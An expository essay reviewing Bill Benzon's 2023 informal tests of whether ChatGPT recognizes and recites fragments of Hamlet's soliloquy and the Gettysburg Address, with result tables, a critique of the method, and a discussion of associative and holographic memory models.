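# Bill Benzon's tests of ChatGPT's memory for famous texts

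## The question and the first prompts, July to early September 2023

Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, can sometimes reproduce a famous text word for word. In the summer of 2023 Bill Benzon, a scholar of literature and cognition, began investigating when ChatGPT does this. He entered short fragments, most of them from Hamlet's "To be or not to be" soliloquy, and studied the responses. Later in September he ran larger sets of fragments from the soliloquy and from Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. The tests were small and informal, usually with one try per prompt, but Benzon published the transcripts, so anyone can check his interpretation.

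Benzon is also a jazz musician, and *William Benzon*, an author page from his publisher, Hachette Book Group, lists him as a cognitive scientist with a doctorate. He collects whole transcripts (59,197 words in his first month with ChatGPT) and reads them closely, a method he compares to literary criticism. He treats the output as though a person had produced it because he has "to start thinking somewhere", but he does not think the program is conscious or assume that it works internally as people do.

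### How ChatGPT produces an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model's guesses are close to random. After each guess, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. After the model has trained on enough text, "right", "around" and "back" all become likely endings.

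To write an answer, the program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different days. Long passages are also hard to recite exactly, because the probability of producing a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. If a passage has 300 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 99 percent, it reproduces the passage without error only about 5 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per token, it succeeds about 74 percent of the time. Settings that favor the most likely tokens reduce this difficulty somewhat, but a model that keeps returning a long text intact must still give the right token a much higher probability than any other at nearly every step.

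A model with only this training is a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. ChatGPT is a chat-tuned model. OpenAI (2022) built it from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, first by training on conversations written by people and then by rewarding the kinds of answers that people ranked higher. This extra training changes how the model responds to a fragment. In a later post, *The role of philosophical thinking in understanding large language models*, Benzon tried three unfinished openings that the computer scientist Murray Shanahan had used to explain next-token prediction. ChatGPT answered "Twinkle, twinkle" with the whole poem. It answered "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with a short paragraph that included the date and the mission, though a bare continuation would have needed only a name. ChatGPT's replies therefore depend both on what the underlying model has retained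 and on how chat-tuning has trained it to respond to fragments, and Benzon's prompts cannot fully separate the two.

### What "memorized" might mean

In discussions of language models, Benzon kept seeing the remark "it's just memorized that", usually made as if it explained something. He wanted to know what the remark meant, and he approached the question through music.

Benzon can learn a piece of music by drilling it. He plays from the page until he is comfortable, looks away to see how far he gets, returns to the page when he is lost, and repeats this until he no longer needs it. More often he hears a tune two, three or five times without setting out to memorize it, then plays it on his trumpet, sometimes perfectly and sometimes with a glitch. He guesses that music has an inner logic, something like a grammar, and that a listener who knows the idiom absorbs a tune in terms of that logic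 without trying. The question is which of these is closer to what a language model does with a text, or whether the model does something else.

Training partly resembles practicing music with the score open, because the procedure checks the model's prediction against the correct next token at every position. But nobody selects *Hamlet* for the model to practice. The soliloquy recurs in the training text because people keep quoting it, much as a popular tune is replayed on the radio.

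### Fragments of the soliloquy

On 31 July 2023 Benzon gave ChatGPT the six words "To be or not to be". ChatGPT named the play, act and scene, then quoted the entire soliloquy, 35 lines by his count, through Hamlet's greeting of Ophelia. He had more or less expected this, but he wanted to know what must have been true for six words to bring back the whole speech, if OpenAI had trained the underlying model only to predict the next word.

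Benzon's answer was that the soliloquy must have appeared many times in the training data, both in copies of the play and on its own as a famous passage, because otherwise training would not have made that exact sequence of words so probable. He had no counts to back this up, though the assumption is very safe for this text. OpenAI now removes duplicate content from its training data on a similar premise, to lower the risk that its models repeat that data.

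On the same page, OpenAI states that the models keep no copies of the texts they learn from, and it compares ChatGPT to a teacher who can explain ideas "without memorizing or reproducing the original materials verbatim". The comparison fits the soliloquy badly because ChatGPT reproduces the speech verbatim, even though its parameters may well contain no file of *Hamlet*. "Memorized" can mean either keeping a copy or being able to recite, and Benzon's test bears only on reciting.

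For a post of 3 September, Benzon tried phrases from further inside the speech, each in a new session so that ChatGPT could not draw on anything earlier in the conversation. It answered "The insolence of office" with 33 lines, worded as in July and missing only the closing words to Ophelia. It answered "The slings and arrows" with just the opening of the soliloquy, as far as "end them", followed by an explanation of the phrase.

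ChatGPT quoted less of the speech in this session, but the part it quoted was the same as in other sessions, where it had also produced the rest. The shorter quotation is therefore not evidence of a weaker memory. Chat-tuning and chance could both affect how much ChatGPT quotes before turning to commentary.

Benzon then looked for a phrase that ChatGPT would fail to identify. He took "and sweat under a" from the line about grunting and sweating under a weary life, avoiding the start of the line because he reasoned that people who memorize Shakespeare memorize whole lines. ChatGPT replied that the message seemed incomplete and asked for more context. When Benzon told it that the phrase came from Hamlet's famous soliloquy, ChatGPT agreed, gave the act and scene, and quoted as "the full line" the opening of the speech, which does not contain the phrase.

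In this last exchange, Benzon had already named the soliloquy, so ChatGPT could quote its most famous lines without connecting the fragment to the text, and the passage it quoted suggests that it made no connection. The first reply is more informative, but it has several possible causes. The fragment starts mid-line and breaks off after "a", before its noun. Its words are also ordinary and could appear in many sentences, whereas hardly anyone writes "the insolence of office" without having Shakespeare in mind. Chat-tuning may also have produced the request for context. OpenAI acknowledged at ChatGPT's launch that training a model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it can answer correctly. One prompt is not enough to distinguish these causes. Benzon wrote that the failure meant something but that he could not say what, and that someone should try more phrases systematically, which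 he began to do within days.

### A flood, a concert and a mathematician

Unlike the soliloquy, most things people ask ChatGPT about have no single famous wording. Benzon wanted an example of that kind, so he chose the flood that struck Johnstown, Pennsylvania, in 1889. He had grown up in the town and thought the flood was of middling importance in American history. His prompt was "Johnstown flood, 1889". He included the year because the town had flooded again in the twentieth century.

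The first answer was an essay in ordinary paragraphs. It covered the failure of the South Fork Dam about 14 miles upstream, the club of wealthy industrialists who used the lake behind it, some 2,209 deaths, and the relief work of Clara Barton and the Red Cross. Benzon judged the answer sound from what he already knew and did not check it against other sources. He realized that ChatGPT might be reciting a text he had never read, so he ran the prompt again in a new session. The second answer had the same core facts in different words. It listed the events in seven numbered points and added a few details, such as clogged spillways.

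The repeat run was a good idea, and Benzon could have concluded more from it than he did. If the model had stored one account as firmly as it had stored the soliloquy, random sampling would have changed little of the wording. Two quite different versions suggest that the probability was spread over many ways of telling the story. In his musical terms, this looks much more like playing by ear. But two sessions are not many, and individual sentences could still have been copied verbatim from a source.

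For his next example Benzon wanted something that had probably been in the training data, but only once or twice. He chose a concert that the trumpeter Dizzy Gillespie gave for the Left Bank Jazz Society in Baltimore. Benzon had attended it and written about it on his blog, New Savanna, in 2013 and in the online magazine *3 Quarks Daily* in 2016, well before ChatGPT's information ended in September 2021. His prompt, worded like a headline, said that Gillespie "plays for" the society in the city's Famous Ballroom. ChatGPT suggested that there was some confusion, since Gillespie had died in 1993. It correctly described the society as a promoter of jazz concerts in Baltimore and said Gillespie might have played in the city at some point. Benzon then explained that he meant an old performance and named both places where he had written about it. ChatGPT apologized and said it could not give details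 of events after September 2021, although the concert had taken place decades earlier.

Later that month he added the mathematician Miriam Yevick to his tests. She had published a paper on holographic logic in 1975. That paper was on the web, along with a few others, an obituary and some of Benzon's own posts, all from before ChatGPT's training cut-off. He asked about her in several sessions, but ChatGPT gave him no information about her.

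He drew up three categories from these cases. A fixed string is a text that ChatGPT recalls word for word, like the soliloquy. An ensemble is a topic that it recalls in varying words, like the flood. A ghost is a topic that was in the training data but that ChatGPT does not recall.

In Benzon's account, repetition determines which of these categories something falls into. When the same words recur many times in varied surroundings, the model learns the words. When a topic recurs in many different tellings, the model links the terms that go with it (Johnstown, flood, 1889, dam), so that some of them can bring up the rest. When neither happens, the text still adds a little evidence about how words go together, but the topic "just dissolves into the net". How often a wording recurs is separate from how often its topic does, so a topic can be very common without the model learning any one account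 of it word for word. Benzon gave no thresholds, and he ended the September post by asking what parameters govern the three types. Other researchers have since tried to answer that question with measurements.

### Whether the ghosts were ever in the data

An observer can see fixed strings and ensembles in the output. Calling something a ghost makes a claim about the training data, which Benzon could not inspect, and he admitted he could only make a plausible guess. His two blank results could have other explanations.

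One possible explanation is that the texts were never in the training data. OpenAI may train on public blogs, but it filters what it collects, so any given post might have been left out. The company still gives outsiders no way to check. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) names Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but otherwise describes its crawled sources in broad groups such as "community and general-interest sites". This explanation is less likely for Yevick, because several documents about her were online and all of them would have to be missing.

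For a few models the check is now easy. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data of its OLMo models, about 3.2 billion documents. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds exact matches between a model's output and that data in about four and a half seconds. Its search engine can also count how often any phrase appears. Someone could use it to pick events that appear in only one or two documents and then ask OLMo about them, which would repeat Benzon's ghost test with the training data available to check. An exact search misses paraphrases, so this would not settle everything.

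The other explanation is that the model had stored something about the concert or about Yevick, but the prompt failed to bring it out. OpenAI warned in 2022 that ChatGPT could claim not to know an answer under one phrasing and then give it correctly under another. Benzon phrased his concert prompt awkwardly, putting a past event in the present tense, and ChatGPT spent much of its reply pointing out that Gillespie was dead.

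Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test around this distinction using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer, both as an unfinished text and with a question at the end. To check whether the model could recall the fact, they asked about it without the passage. The strongest of their 13 models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when answering without intermediate reasoning. The smallest, with one billion parameters, had failed to store 85 percent.

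So a blank answer can mean either thing, and which is more likely depends a good deal on the model. GPT-3.5 was not among the models tested, and a concert review posted in two places is surely harder to retain than a fact from Wikipedia. Benzon may therefore still be right about his ghosts. But he could have run a rough version of the storage test by pasting in the first half of his own review and letting ChatGPT continue it.

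## The fragment tests on Hamlet and the Gettysburg Address, September 2023

### Thirteen fragments of the soliloquy

Benzon's first post on the soliloquy was *What must be the case that ChatGPT would have memorized*. Nine days later, on 12 September 2023, he reported a larger test in *To be or not* (2023). He entered thirteen fragments of the speech, each in a new session. Four came from the start of a line and nine from inside a line. Each prompt contained only the fragment, with no indication that he wanted to know its source.

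Benzon sorted these fragments only by position. Under the grammatical categories he introduced the next day, six of the nine interior fragments are coherent and three are boundary-crossing, such as "country from whose bourn", which stops before the subject and verb of its clause. Identifying a fragment means naming or reciting its source, while locating it means showing where it appears in the source.

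| Fragment | Type | Identified | Located | After a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether 'tis nobler | Opening | Yes | Only by reciting the whole speech | No hint |
| Or to take arms | Opening | Yes | Yes | No hint |
| No more: and by a sleep | Opening | Yes | Yes | No hint |
| That flesh is heir to | Opening | Yes | No, invented line | No hint |
| what dreams may come | Interior, coherent | Yes | Yes | No hint |
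| calamity of so long life | Interior, coherent | No | No | No hint |
| others that we know not of? | Interior, coherent | No | No | No hint |
| make cowards of us all | Interior, coherent | No, twice | No | No hint |
| does make cowards of us all | Interior, coherent | Yes | Only by reciting most of the speech | No hint |
| native hue of resolution | Interior, coherent | No | No | No hint |
| country from whose bourn | Interior, boundary-crossing | Yes | Only by reciting most of the speech | No hint |
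| merit of the unworthy takes | Interior, boundary-crossing | No | No | No hint |
| name of action. Soft you now | Interior, boundary-crossing | No | No | Told "It's from Hamlet", agreed but gave no place |

ChatGPT identified all four opening fragments. It answered "Whether 'tis nobler" with the entire soliloquy and no comment, and "No more: and by a sleep" with just the five lines around it. It attributed "That flesh is heir to" to *Hamlet* but gave the full line as "That flesh is heir to all — but all shall die", which is not in the play.

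By Benzon's count, ChatGPT identified two of the nine interior fragments, but his transcript shows three. He seems to have included "does make cowards of us all", a follow-up, in the total but not in the number identified. The score is two of eight without that fragment or three of nine with it.

In the follow-up, Benzon expected ChatGPT to identify "make cowards of us all", because people often quote the line "Thus conscience does make cowards of us all" on its own. ChatGPT instead offered a sample sentence about not letting fear make cowards of us all. In a new session Benzon added the word "does", and ChatGPT recited most of the soliloquy. He then tried the shorter version again and got an inspirational piece about courage. If both versions had the same chance of success, the longer one would succeed and the shorter one fail twice at most 15 percent of the time, so the result is suggestive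 but could be luck. One plausible explanation is that "make cowards of us all" appears in ordinary sentences about fear, while the old-fashioned "does make" points to Shakespeare.

In most of the failures, ChatGPT fluently explained the fragment without identifying its source. It took "calamity of so long life" as a remark about old age, and when Benzon clicked the thumbs-down button, it listed six troubles of growing old. It connected "others that we know not of?" with Kant and H.P. Lovecraft. It suggested that "takes" in "merit of the unworthy takes", which Benzon had typed with a stray apostrophe, might mean opinions. A chat-tuned model explains what a user types, and any of these phrases can be explained without knowing its source.

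The long recitations also varied slightly more than the term "fixed string" suggests. When prompted with "country from whose bourn", ChatGPT skipped the line about the whips and scorns of time and continued correctly from the next. In July it had written "great pith and moment", but the September recitations have "great pitch and moment", and one of them adds "these" before "fardels". The early printed texts of *Hamlet* differ on both points, so the model had probably learned from more than one version and could mix them.

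### Twelve fragments of the Gettysburg Address

The next day Benzon published a tidier test, *Entry points into the memory stream* (2023), on the Gettysburg Address. He first pasted in the whole speech and asked whether ChatGPT recognized it. It did, but it called the complete text "the opening" of the address. He then entered four fragments of each type, again in separate sessions. Partway through the boundary-crossing set, he started adding the hint "It's a fragment from a very well-known speech" when ChatGPT failed.

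| Fragment | Type | Identified | Located | After a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four score and seven years ago | Opening | Yes | Yes | No hint |
| Now we are engaged in a great civil war | Opening | Yes | No, called the opening line | No hint |
| But, in a larger sense, we can not dedicate | Opening | Yes | Yes, recited onward from it | No hint |
| It is for us the living | Opening | Yes | No, called the opening phrase | No hint |
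| a new nation, conceived in Liberty | Coherent | Yes | Yes | No hint |
| to dedicate a portion of that field | Coherent | No | No | No hint |
| to be dedicated here to the unfinished work | Coherent | Yes | No, quoted the ending | No hint |
| we take increased devotion | Coherent | Yes | No, quoted the wrong part of the right sentence | No hint |
| Liberty, and dedicated | Boundary-crossing | No | No | No hint |
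| long endure. We are | Boundary-crossing | No | No | Identified, not located |
| fought here have thus | Boundary-crossing | No | No | Identified, inside a very long quotation |
| in vain—that this | Boundary-crossing | No | No | Identified, half the fragment in the quotation |

Without a hint, ChatGPT identified all four opening fragments, three of the four coherent ones and none of the boundary-crossing ones. In response to the coherent fragment it missed, "to dedicate a portion of that field", it suggested a community garden, a playground and a soccer field. Benzon gave the hint for three fragments, and ChatGPT then identified all three. He had tested "Liberty, and dedicated" before he thought of the hint, and he didn't retest it.

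### Identifying and locating

In the Hamlet post, Benzon had used "identified" and "located" more or less interchangeably. ChatGPT's replies to the Gettysburg fragments led him to distinguish between knowing that a fragment comes from a particular text and pinpointing its place in that text. By his count, ChatGPT misplaced four of the seven fragments it had identified without help.

Two of those four errors were only half wrong. ChatGPT called "It is for us the living" the opening phrase of the address, then quoted the correct sentence from the third paragraph. It correctly placed "we take increased devotion" in the concluding sentence, but quoted a part of that sentence that lacks the fragment. So ChatGPT can also describe a fragment's position correctly but misquote the surrounding words, or the reverse. A long quotation is weak evidence that it located a fragment, since reciting a whole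 speech includes every fragment of it.

When ChatGPT misplaced a fragment of the Gettysburg Address, it either put the fragment at the very beginning or quoted from the very end, the two parts that people quote most. For four different fragments it presented some version of the ending ("government of the people, by the people, for the people") as the full sentence or quotation, and the same phrase appears in its replies to three others. One of the four was "in vain—that this". Benzon noted that the passage ChatGPT quoted contained the fragment's last two words, but ChatGPT also produced that passage for "we take increased devotion" and "long endure", so the overlap may be an accident.

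The hint raises a similar doubt, because ChatGPT might guess the Gettysburg Address when told that any solemn English words come from a very well-known speech. Benzon did not try the hint with fragments of other speeches or with invented ones, so the three successes do not show how much the fragments contributed. The best evidence that they contributed something is ChatGPT's response to "fought here have thus." It named the address only as a possibility, then quoted about two thirds of it, stopping at the end of the sentence that contains the fragment.

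ChatGPT's trouble locating fragments may come partly from the order in which language models learn and write text. In *RECALL*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a line of the US national anthem and asked for the lines before and after it. It got the next line right but repeatedly got the previous one wrong. They then tried asking for the lines around the given one first, and then having the model pick the answer out of its own reply. With two later models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, this worked on all the famous texts they tried.

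In Benzon's sessions, ChatGPT often stated a fragment's position in its first sentence, before quoting anything. When it recited the text first, as it did with "But, in a larger sense, we can not dedicate", it gave the right position. Some of the errors may therefore have occurred because ChatGPT stated the position before quoting the text, and not because of a gap in what the model had stored. Benzon also never asked for a fragment's position, so he scored whatever ChatGPT gave unprompted.

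### Does grammar decide what ChatGPT recognizes?

Benzon concluded that ChatGPT's identification is reliable for fragments from the start of a sentence, fairly reliable for coherent fragments from inside one, and "not at all reliable" for fragments that cross grammatical boundaries. The Gettysburg results fit this conclusion, as ChatGPT identified seven of the eight fragments of the first two types and none of the four that crossed boundaries. If fragment type made no difference, all seven successes would fall among those eight about once in a hundred times.

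The Hamlet results give no support to the idea that ChatGPT identifies grammatical units more easily than other fragments. It identified two of the six coherent interior fragments and one of the three boundary-crossing ones, the same rate. It missed the well-formed phrases "native hue of resolution" and "calamity of so long life" but identified the incomplete "country from whose bourn." "No more: and by a sleep" runs across a strong pause and breaks off in the middle of a phrase, yet ChatGPT placed it exactly. Like the other opening fragments, it starts a line of verse, which can begin almost anywhere in a sentence. The test gives some support to an advantage for line openings, since ChatGPT identified all four of them but only three of the nine interior fragments. If position made no difference, there would be about a 5 percent chance of a split at least that favorable to openings.

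Benzon had expected line openings to work well because of his experience as a musician. A player who gets lost in a tune usually can't restart at an arbitrary note and has to go back to an "access point", often the beginning of a line. Human recall of familiar texts seems to work somewhat like this. Rubin (1977), in *Very long-term memory for prose and verse*, asked undergraduates to recall five passages they had learned growing up in America. The students remembered only parts of the passages, but they remembered them exactly, and those parts tended to begin and end where a speaker would pause for breath.

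Benzon also inferred that ChatGPT's memory, like human memory, is an active, structured process. Rubin's results support this less because they are consistent with a simple chain of passively stored pieces of wording, each triggering recall of the next. They also concern where people start and stop when reciting, which is a different task from recognizing a fragment someone else has chosen.

Several other differences between the fragments, including length, could explain the results. In the Gettysburg test, the opening fragments average 7.5 words, the coherent ones 6.25 and the boundary-crossing ones 3.75, and longer fragments have fewer possible sources. But length can't fully explain the Gettysburg results, because the four-word "we take increased devotion" succeeded and the seven-word "to dedicate a portion of that field" failed. Nor does it explain the Hamlet results, because the interior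 fragments were slightly longer on average than the opening ones (5 words against 4.5).

Benzon typed every opening fragment with an initial capital and nearly every interior fragment without one. A capital "Or" or "That" is a small clue that a line or sentence starts there, and a language model may represent the capitalized word with a different token.

Another possible explanation is how distinctive the wording is. "Bourn" is a rare word that most readers know only from Hamlet's speech, whereas a parks department could easily write "to dedicate a portion of that field". Frequent quotation probably matters too. "What dreams may come" is also the title of a novel and a film, both of which ChatGPT mentioned. If both explanations are right, a fragment may be easy to identify when its exact words usually appear near the name of their source and seldom anywhere else. That would account for the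 difference that "does" made. But it wouldn't explain why ChatGPT failed to identify "native hue of resolution", since hardly anyone writes those words without quoting or echoing Shakespeare. Either some other factor matters, or ChatGPT could have identified the phrase but didn't on that one occasion.

### How little one try can show

A study of ChatGPT by D'Souza and Mimno (2023), *The Chatbot and the Canon*, makes the second possibility quite believable. They tried to retrieve 240 poems by 60 poets. ChatGPT produced 26 of the poems when they entered only the first line, and 72 when they named the poet and asked for the full text of the poem beginning with that line. So the first line alone failed to retrieve at least 46 poems that ChatGPT could recite. Given only that line, it often wrote a new poem instead.

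A first line is an opening fragment, and ChatGPT identified the source of every opening fragment Benzon tested. The two results are compatible, because D'Souza and Mimno used many less famous texts and counted a success only when ChatGPT returned most of the poem, allowing edits of up to 30 percent of its length. Benzon required only that ChatGPT name the source. Still, D'Souza and Mimno's figures show that a chat-tuned model may have memorized a text and not recite it when given a fragment. They don't show whether the explicit request or the poet's name improved recall, since the longer prompt added both.

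Repeating a prompt also changed the outcome. On a single day in July 2023, ChatGPT refused to give the text of Sylvia Plath's "Daddy", citing copyright, and then supplied it. It also retrieved different poems in two runs of the whole set on the same day. D'Souza and Mimno ended up grouping the poems into those ChatGPT always retrieved, those it retrieved about half the time, and those it never retrieved. Nearly all of Benzon's "yes" and "no" entries came from single tries, so they could hide the same range of reliability.

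If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) gives an example in which a model fails to reproduce a training text if it always picks the most likely next token, because the correct token ranks second at one point. With random sampling, the same model has a 16.2 percent chance of producing the text on each try, and about a 95 percent chance of producing it at least once in 17 tries.

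However, more attempts can't uncover every memorized text. Under one threshold in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a text can count as memorized even if it would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce. Naming a source is much easier than reproducing a long passage, but the formula applies to both. If ChatGPT identifies a fragment half the time, half of all single-try tests will miss that ability.

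### A better version of the test

Even 20 repeats of each prompt in new sessions would help a lot. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a single failure rules out only success rates above 95 percent, while 20 failures in 20 tries rule out rates above about 14 percent.

The fragments also need to be more alike. All of them could be five words long and in lower case, with half taken from the start of a line and half from inside one. Each half would have equal numbers of coherent and boundary-crossing fragments. Verse makes this possible because its lines and sentences often start in different places. Matching the fragments for frequency is harder with ChatGPT, whose training data is closed, but phrase counts are available for open models such as OLMo. Each session should use the same question about the source, followed by a separate question about the neighboring words. Testing invented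 fragments, with and without the hint, would show how often the model guesses a famous speech.

Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) used this kind of control in *GhazalBench*. They gave models Shakespeare's name and a line from one of the sonnets and asked for the next line, sometimes also supplying two of the next line's words or all of them in scrambled order. They removed the initial capitals from these words so that capitalization would not reveal their position. Without any supplied words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 96.3 percent of the lines and GPT-5.2 completed 92.6 percent, so a test on recent models would need harder fragments than whole lines.

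In a test on Persian poems, Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, could complete only 0.2 percent of the couplets by the poet Hafez. When given three possible continuations, it picked the right verse 51.6 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Giving ChatGPT a choice of sources for "native hue of resolution" might also have revealed knowledge that its free replies didn't show, although a model can sometimes pick the right answer from style alone.

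Running the same fragments on a base model and its chat-tuned version would also be useful. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh compared two such pairs on the sonnets. The base version of Gemma 2 9B completed 20.6 percent of the lines, and the chat-tuned version completed 4.6 percent. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 8.3 and 2.0 percent. The chat-tuned models received an instruction, while the base models received only the poet's name and the line, which may explain part of the gap.

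## The argument for associative and holographic memory, from September 2023

Later in September 2023 Benzon tried to explain his results by arguing that ChatGPT's language model behaves like an associative memory, in which part of a stored item retrieves the whole. Soon afterwards he argued that this memory works like a hologram. The case for associative memory is fairly good, but the case for holography is much weaker because other kinds of memory could have produced the same results.

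### From a court witness to associative recall

Benzon started with a trial described in *Remembering*, a 1932 study of human recall by the psychologist F. C. Bartlett. A magistrate asked a Swazi woman how she had been hit on the head. She began with getting up at daybreak, then listed what she had done and whom she had met. He interrupted twice. Both times she replied that she was coming to it, and she continued in order until she reached the blow. Bartlett added that interrupting such a witness tended to produce sulky silence or confusion.

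Benzon took this to mean that the woman could recall the day only by starting at its beginning. He suggested that people without clocks have no marked times from which to start recalling a day's events. He compared her to the musician who loses his place in a tune and has to start again.

The trial supports this less well than Benzon thought. When the woman said "I have not got there yet", she evidently already had the blow in mind and knew roughly when in the day it came. She may have been telling the story in the order she thought proper. Bartlett was also describing memory for events, as Benzon noted, whereas the soliloquy is a fixed sequence of words.

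If a person had recited the whole soliloquy after hearing six words of it, Benzon would have called this associative recall. UC Santa Barbara's *Energy and memory* uses a similar example, a listener who recalls an entire song from its first notes.

Reciting a speech from its opening words is weak evidence, though, because a simple chain, in which each run of words triggers the next, could reach the end without treating the speech as a unit. ChatGPT's response to "The insolence of office", a phrase from the middle of the speech, is better evidence. It recited the speech from the beginning, which a chain that only runs forward could not do from that phrase. Something must have connected the phrase to the whole speech, or at least to its name or opening.

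Benzon then extended the idea to topics. He described "Johnstown flood, 1889" as a low-resolution version of a complex set of events. The phrase gives a place, a kind of event and a year, which together identify one flood. He treated it like the boundary-crossing fragments of the Gettysburg Address. In both cases a more or less arbitrary phrase is linked to something larger, either a topic or a text.

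"Low resolution" is a loose description of that prompt. A blurred photograph keeps the layout of the original, but three search terms don't preserve the layout of an essay about a flood. A library catalog can also find a book by place, subject and date. The prompt does show that ChatGPT can retrieve a topic from a few of its features, which is enough to support the associative claim.

### A small associative memory

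A memory of this kind can be very simple. Let two texts be the patterns A = (1, 1, 1, 1) and B = (1, −1, 1, −1). To store a pattern, multiply each of its numbers by every other and by itself, and arrange the products in a square table. Adding the tables for the two patterns gives the memory:

W = AAᵀ + BBᵀ

No entry in W belongs to only one text. The entry in row 1, column 2, for instance, is 1 from A plus −1 from B, which makes 0. To recall something, multiply W by a cue c:

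Wc = (A·c)A + (B·c)B

Here A·c measures how well the cue matches A, and B·c measures how well it matches B. The output is a mixture of the stored patterns, weighted by these matches.

The cue (1, 1, 0, 0) is the first half of A with the rest blank. Its match is 2 with A and 0 with B, so the output is 2A, and half of the pattern has recalled all of it. The cue (1, 0, 1, 0) matches both patterns equally, so the output is 2A + 2B = (4, 0, 4, 0), which selects neither. Similarly, a phrase common to many texts doesn't identify any one of them.

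With one more position filled in, the cue (1, 1, 1, 0) gives 3A + B = (4, 2, 4, 2), which becomes A if a final step keeps only the sign of each number. Benzon's hint that a fragment came from a very well-known speech may have worked similarly. He suggested that the model's activation space, the space of its internal states, might have a "famous speech" region. The hint described the text but did not supply more of its words, so the comparison holds only if the model also stored facts about the text, such as that it is a speech.

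Repetition has a similar effect. If A is stored three times and B once, the ambiguous cue (1, 0, 1, 0) gives 6A + 2B = (8, 4, 8, 4), whose signs again match A. This resembles ChatGPT's tendency to answer Gettysburg fragments with "government of the people", probably the most quoted words in the speech.

The example is much simpler than ChatGPT. It returns a whole pattern at once, while ChatGPT writes one token at a time and each new token becomes part of the next cue. But it shows that in a non-holographic memory, repetition, ambiguous cues and helpful hints can all have the effects Benzon saw.

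### What a hologram is, and what Benzon claimed

To make an optical hologram, one splits a laser beam in two with a half-silvered mirror. One half, the reference beam, goes straight to a photographic plate, and the other bounces off an object first. The two beams form an interference pattern that looks nothing like the object, and the plate records it. Shining the reference beam through the developed plate recreates the light that came from the object, and a viewer sees a three-dimensional image. Every point of the object has affected every point of the plate, so the image is visible through any part of the plate.

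A plate can also record two objects together if light from the second object replaces the reference beam. Light from either object will afterwards bring back an image of the other. One plate can hold many such pairs, but the images become less sharp as more pairs are added.

These properties appealed to people who studied the brain. The psychologist Karl Lashley had found that when he removed brain tissue from rats that had learned a maze, the damage to their performance depended on how much he removed and not on where, as it would with a hologram. Benzon learned of the idea of holographic memory in 1969 from an article by the neuroscientist Karl Pribram in *Scientific American* and later published on it with the linguist David Hays.

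In the autumn of 2023, Benzon applied the idea of holographic memory to ChatGPT. In his account, the model's parameters (weights) are the holographic memory, with all the training texts superimposed in them. Training determines how each word in its context correlates with every other word. The prompt acts as the reference beam, and the program goes through the whole memory each time it produces a piece of output.

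He took this last idea from Miriam Yevick, the mathematician ChatGPT had told him nothing about. In her 1975 paper she called holographic recognition "one-shot" because a single illumination searches the entire store. Benzon knew that a computer performs many sequential operations to produce one token. He regarded those operations as the machinery that implements the associative memory, and producing a token as one basic act of that memory.

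He also drew a conclusion about how the model organizes what it has learned. He and Hays had argued that when Homer compares Achilles to a lion, the comparison isolates a style of fighting that the two share despite their different bodies. Benzon thought that language models do something similar when they rewrite plain prose in the manner of Hemingway. If so, they represent style as a pattern laid over the content, and can separate that pattern from one text and apply it to another. The fragment tests provide no evidence for or against this idea.

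Benzon's 2023 working paper, *Discursive Competence in ChatGPT, Part 2*, concludes only that ChatGPT "may have" an associative memory along the lines suggested by holography. He proposed no specific model, and said he knew little more about the research on associative recall than that it existed. He called his notes on the holographic version "quick and dirty", but also wrote in them that he thought holography was more than a metaphor.

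### Associative memory without holography

Researchers had separated associative memory from holographic memory more than fifty years earlier. In *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969) argued that other devices could improve on the features that make a hologram attractive as a model of memory. They explained the point at more length in a 1970 review, which Benzon recommends and which Willshaw reprinted in his doctoral thesis, *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (1971).

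One of their devices, the associative net, is a grid of input lines and output lines with a switch at every crossing. To store a pair of patterns, the net turns on the switch wherever an active input line meets an active output line. To recall the second pattern, it sends pulses along the first pattern's active input lines. An output line fires only if it receives as many pulses as there are active input lines. Many pairs can share the same switches, and at best the net uses about 69 percent of the switches' theoretical capacity. It also works with damaged switches or incomplete cues if each pattern has more active lines and fewer pairs are stored.

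Like a hologram, the net spreads its memories over a shared store and tolerates damage, but it needs no laser or interference pattern. Kohonen (1972) likewise distinguished this switching matrix from simulated holographic memories.

"Holographic" could mean only that the memory spreads its items over a shared store and superimposes them. In that sense the matrix W is already holographic, and the word implies nothing about interference or beams. Benzon's tests do not establish even this weaker claim, because part-to-whole recall does not require superimposed items. An ordinary search engine stores each document separately and can still find *Hamlet* from four words.

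A stricter meaning would require an operation that comes from holography, and some psychologists have proposed one for human memory. Michael Jones and Douglas Mewhort's 2007 model of word meaning, another of Benzon's recommended readings, uses circular convolution. This operation combines two lists of n numbers, x and y, into a single list z of the same length:

z_j = Σ x_k · y_((j−k) mod n), summed over k from 0 to n − 1

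Every number in z depends on all of x and all of y. The model adds many such combinations together, and a related operation can use x to recover a noisy copy of y from the sum. This claim is specific enough that a researcher could test it by looking for the operation inside a language model, but they could not tell from Benzon's transcripts whether it is there.

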